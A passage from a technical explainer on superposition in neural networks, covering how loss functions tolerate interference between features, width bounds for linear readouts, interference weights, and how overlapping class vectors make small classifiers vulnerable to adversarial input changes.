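The first two rows differ mainly in the output function. The ReLU allows squared error to keep more features than dimensions, so the 2022 diagrams would look quite different with linear outputs. Comparing the first and third rows isolates the effect of the loss, and cross-entropy's tolerance for interference matters most clearly there. The last two rows show that this advantage largely disappears when the layer has room for every class and the penalty determines what the network can represent. Minority collapse is therefore good evidence about length limits but provides little evidence about overlap.

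The 2022 and 2026 sets of phase diagrams both come from networks trained with squared error, and Guo and colleagues say it remains to be verified whether their results extend to other losses. The claim that cross-entropy moves the boundary towards keeping more classes is based on the derivations and on related results for imbalanced classifiers, not on a direct measurement of the boundary under both losses.

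Changing only the loss in the 2022 model would not isolate the loss's effect. The model's inputs often contain several active features of different strengths, while softmax cross-entropy normally needs one correct class. Its ReLU would also discard the negative logits that help reduce cross-entropy. A fairer test would use linear outputs, one active class per input, and the same length penalty under both losses. Class frequency could then replace importance on one axis, since each class's loss is weighted by its frequency times its importance.

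## Where the tolerance ends

Softmax cross-entropy tolerates interference when each input has one correct answer, a softmax reads the layer directly, and new inputs resemble the training data. Neural networks often don't meet these conditions, because a passage of text has many properties at once, most layers feed other layers, and an input can combine features that never occurred together in training.

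### Two active features in the pentagon

The pentagon's ranking fails when features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, because their vectors add up to one that points exactly along the absent feature 2:

w₁ + w₃ = 2cos(72°)w₂ = 0.618w₂

At scale a, feature 2 has a logit 0.427a higher than either active feature, so a larger scale only gives the wrong answer more probability. If the target gives each active feature a probability of one half, the cross-entropy is 1.51 at a = 1, compared with 1.61 for a uniform guess. It rises to 4.30 at a = 10, where feature 2 gets 97 per cent of the probability.

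Neighbouring features do much better. If features 1 and 2 are active, both have logits of 1.309a and the highest of the others is −0.5a. Five of the ten possible pairs are neighbours, and the other five fail in the same way as features 1 and 3. Without biases, no choice of readout vectors in the plane can make all ten pairs rank correctly. If every feature can rank first for some input, the tips of the readout vectors form a convex pentagon, and the two highest scores always belong to neighbouring corners. Four dimensions are enough, because the five vectors can then form a regular simplex, where any two active features score 0.75 and the other three score −0.5.

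Softmax probabilities add up to one, so they cannot show which set of features is present, and extra width does not change this. A probability of one half for each of two features could mean that both are present, or that only one is and it is unclear which. Softmax can also give a weaker feature a very low probability even when nothing interferes with it. Suppose five features have perpendicular vectors, and one is active at strength 1 and another at strength 0.5. At a = 10, the weaker feature gets a probability of only 0.007. Binary cross-entropy avoids these problems by treating each feature separately, but in the pentagon with tied readouts, no fixed threshold separates active features from inactive ones. Feature 1 scores 0.191 when it is active together with feature 3, and 0.309 when it is inactive and feature 2 is active alone.

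*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes alternating interference, where only one of two overlapping features is present, from simultaneous interference, where both are. If the overlap is c, the readout of feature A is c when only B is present, 1 when only A is present, and 1 + c when both are. To handle alternating interference, the network only has to tell c from 1, which a softmax does easily. To handle simultaneous interference, it also has to treat 1 and 1 + c as the same answer, which is much harder for a softmax or a GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU.

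Simultaneous interference is also much rarer when features are sparse, and Gurnee and colleagues conclude that it does not matter for sufficiently rare, uncorrelated features. That is reasonable for a single pair of features, but a layer may hold thousands. In the networks that Guo and colleagues trained, an average of 50 of the 10,000 features were active at once, and every readout contained interference from all of them.

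Some features in language models exclude one another. The current and previous word can form only one two-word phrase, so "social security" and "prime factors" never occur at the same position. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons in the Pythia language models that responded to 21 such phrases. Many of the neurons they found also responded to a wide range of unrelated phrases, but the summed activity of three of them separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed. This is good evidence that trained networks use overlap for features that exclude one another. We can infer little from it about properties that occur together, such as the topic, language and tone of a passage.

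### Readable values in hidden layers

A hidden layer's vector goes to more weights and nonlinear functions rather than directly to a softmax. If a neuron in the next layer uses the strength of an absent feature and the readout is 0.309, the neuron computes with 0.309 instead of 0, even if another feature has a higher readout.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation*, work out the width that accurate linear readouts require. Their layer holds a weighted sum of n feature vectors, of which at most k have nonzero strengths, all between −1 and 1. Each readout must be within a fixed error ε of the feature's true strength, for every possible combination of k features. The necessary width is at least of order

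(k²/log k) × log(n/k)

and a width of order k² log n is enough. For a fixed k, the number of features can therefore still grow exponentially with the width. The expensive part is the number of features active at once. Nonlinear decoding is much cheaper and needs a width of order only k log(n/k). A decoder can, for example, search for the smallest set of strengths, measured by the sum of their absolute values, that reproduces the layer's vector exactly. A single neuron cannot carry out such a search.

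The upper bound comes from random vectors. If every cosine is below ε/k, then k active features add less than ε to any readout, even if all their interference has the same sign. Halving the permitted cosine requires four times the width, so the bound grows as k². For a million features and an error below one half, the formula in the proof gives 6,400 dimensions for five active features and 25,800 for ten. At these widths, random vectors have a 99 per cent chance of meeting the condition.

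The lower bound extends the rank argument that gave the minimum squared error of n − d. It uses Noga Alon's theorem that a low-rank matrix with ones on its diagonal must have some large entries elsewhere. Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every group of about n/(4k) features. If the layer is too narrow, each group contains a pair in which one feature changes the other's readout by more than ε/k. It follows by counting that at least 2k features each change the same readout by more than ε/k. At least k of these changes have the same sign, so activating k of those features together produces an error above ε.

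The lower bound holds even under a looser standard of accuracy. Garg and colleagues prove the same bound for features that are either on or off, where each readout only has to be above its own threshold when the feature is on and below it otherwise. Adding a bias and a ReLU does not change the bound, because neither can alter the order of a readout's values. The extra width is therefore needed because each readout must work by itself, whatever other features are active, and not because squared error requires exact values.

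How far this applies to a trained network depends on the words "every possible combination". Interference from k random features usually cancels in part, and its standard deviation is only about √(k/d). By the same kind of estimate as for associative memory, all the active features in a typical combination outscore all the inactive ones if

d > 2k(√(log n) + √(log k))²

For a million features with ten active, this is about 550 dimensions instead of 25,800. Guo and colleagues likewise found that the critical width of their trained networks grew roughly in proportion to the number of active features. Shi and colleagues point out that bounds of this kind can seem to conflict when they assume different decoders, feature distributions or permitted errors. A combination of features that almost never occurs adds little to the average training loss, so training may succeed at a width well below the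 one Garg and colleagues require. The network can then fail when such a combination occurs.

The overlap between feature directions is also an unreliable measure of internal interference. Feature j disturbs the readout of feature i only through vᵢ·wⱼ, so two features can have similar directions without interfering if each readout is perpendicular to the other feature. Garg and colleagues construct layers in which all feature directions nearly coincide and every readout is still accurate. Such layers need long vectors, because if all feature and readout vectors have length one and the permitted error is small, different features must be almost perpendicular.

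### Can later margins absorb the errors?

A possible reply to the argument about readable values is that, in a network trained with cross-entropy, an error in a hidden layer affects the loss only by changing the logits that enter the final softmax. Once the loss has saturated, small changes in those logits barely affect it, so the gradient for removing the interference in the hidden layer is small.

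For the pentagon at a = 10, the smallest margin is 6.9 and the loss is 0.002. An error in an earlier layer that lowers every margin by 2 raises the loss to only 0.015, but one that lowers every margin by 8 raises it to 1.94. The final margin can therefore keep the loss low despite moderate errors, as long as later layers do not enlarge them. Where several next words are plausible, the margins between them are small and give less protection.

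Later layers can also remove some interference along the way. For a feature that is either on or off, with readout x, two ReLU neurons can compute

ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5)

This function is exactly 0 when x is below 0.25 and exactly 1 when x is above 0.75, so it removes any interference smaller than 0.25. But it takes two neurons per feature, and a layer in superposition may hold far more features than the next layer has neurons. Later layers also cannot distinguish between inputs that produce the same vector. In the pentagon, for example, features 1 and 3 both at strength 1 produce exactly the same vector as feature 2 at strength 0.618.

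How these effects balance is an empirical question, and the available evidence is indirect. The fact-storing networks of Garcia and colleagues needed clear margins to cope with imperfect attention, which supports the idea that margins absorb earlier errors, but only in a small artificial task. Gurnee and colleagues measured the loss of full language models after setting a single neuron that responded to French text to zero. Loss on French text rose by an average of 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. Larger models may absorb such damage better, or they may have more neurons that respond to French. The experiment also removed a useful signal, so it doesn't directly test what happens when unwanted signals leak in.

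A direct measurement would subtract the interference from the hidden readouts, leave the signal alone and record the change in cross-entropy. But as Shi and colleagues explain, the features of a trained network are usually unknown and have to be estimated. Work on interference weights comes closer to the problem. These weights are connections between features that arise from superposition and are not part of the computation the network needs. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider them a central obstacle to explaining a network's behaviour in general instead of one example at a time. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* extends the work from toy models to a language model. Both papers are meant to make networks easier to understand, and interference weights make that harder even if they have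 no effect on the loss.

### Small changes to the input

Even with one correct answer and a softmax that reads the layer directly, a low loss on ordinary inputs does not guarantee correct answers on slightly altered ones. Suppose only feature 1 is active in the pentagon, so the input is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The smallest change that brings feature 2 level with it gives the input

(0.862, 0.138, 0.224, 0, −0.224)

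Feature 1 is still much the strongest, but the logits of features 1 and 2 are equal, and any further change in the same direction makes feature 2 win. The change has length 0.372. With five perpendicular vectors, the smallest change that produces a tie has length 0.707, and it makes the two features equally strong in the input itself. Nearly three quarters of the squared length of the pentagon's change comes from features 3 and 5, which are neither the correct answer nor the new one. They can influence the result only because their vectors overlap with the others. (If strengths cannot be negative, the smallest change has length 0.465.)

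As with the 100 classes on a circle, a larger logit scale does not help. Raising a from 10 to 30 reduces the loss on the original input from 0.002 to about 0.000000002, but the distance to the boundary remains 0.372.

Stevinson and colleagues tested this effect in narrow linear networks, on a task where they could calculate the correct answer. Each input has one block of numbers per class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest total. An attack counted as successful only if it changed the network's prediction but not the correct class.

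As in the pentagon, the theoretically best attack changes each input number in proportion to the overlap between its class vector and the difference of the two competing class vectors. Attacks found by gradient search closely matched this prediction, including in a version with biases and ReLU outputs. The match was weaker for Square Attack, a search method that does not use gradients, with a cosine similarity of 0.55 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

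Attacks became more effective as Stevinson and colleagues packed more classes into the same width:

| Classes per dimension | Accuracy under attack, two dimensions | Accuracy under attack, five dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 per cent | 92.0 per cent |
| 2 | 75.8 per cent | 87.2 per cent |
| 3 | 31.0 per cent | 59.0 per cent |
| 4 | 11.1 per cent | 33.5 per cent |

More classes also tend to bring the two largest totals closer together, which would make attacks easier even without interference. But this effect cannot explain why ten classes in five dimensions kept 87.2 per cent accuracy when eight classes in two dimensions kept only 11.1 per cent. In another test, all 1,000 attempts to attack networks with as many dimensions as classes failed. The figures below 100 per cent in the table's first row may therefore include mistakes that the networks make without an attack.

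The same mechanism can explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another. The best attack depends only on the overlaps, so two networks whose arrangements differ only by a rotation have the same weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to represent seven classes in two dimensions and varied how often different classes' inputs were active together. When the inputs were independent, networks trained from different random starting points arranged the classes differently, and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. Linking the inputs in pairs raised this to 33 per cent. When the inputs were all linked in a ring, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred.

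### Image classifiers under attack

No such formula for the correct answer exists for photographs, so Stevinson and colleagues tested whether they could predict an attack's side effects from the class vectors. They trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, on four image collections, with a narrow layer just before the logits. An attack that changes the classification from truck to car also changes the logits of other classes, such as horse and ship. For each successful attack, the researchers compared these changes with those predicted from the overlaps between class vectors, leaving out the original class and the new one.

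The correlation was 0.89 for CIFAR-10's ten classes in two dimensions and 0.16 in ten dimensions. For CIFAR-100's 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 in 20 dimensions to 0.34 in 100. Low accuracy doesn't explain the high correlation in narrow networks. The narrowest CIFAR-10 transformers were only 59 per cent accurate on unaltered images, but a ResNet-50 network with the same two-dimensional layer reached 94.5 per cent and still had a correlation of 0.80. Some of the decline may come from the number of dimensions itself, since an attack in a plane has few directions in which to cross a given boundary and will often resemble the predicted attack.

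Like a narrow layer, strong weight decay can produce the pattern by crowding the classes, even when the layer has ample room for them. In transformers with 384 dimensions before the ten logits, 29 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation under weaker weight decay, but only 6 did under stronger decay. The correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

These results explain the form of the attacks better than they explain why the classifiers are so vulnerable. Removing the bottleneck, by going from two dimensions to ten, raised the transformers' accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images from 58 to 89 per cent. Their accuracy under attack, with pixel changes of at most 2/255 of the full range, rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 per cent. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient to create such weaknesses, and they expect other causes to matter more in some networks.

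All these networks were trained with cross-entropy, so the experiments cannot show whether squared error would make a narrow classifier more or less robust. Squared error has no obvious advantage here, because with linear outputs it can reach its minimum with two classes merged, which leaves no margin at the boundary between them.
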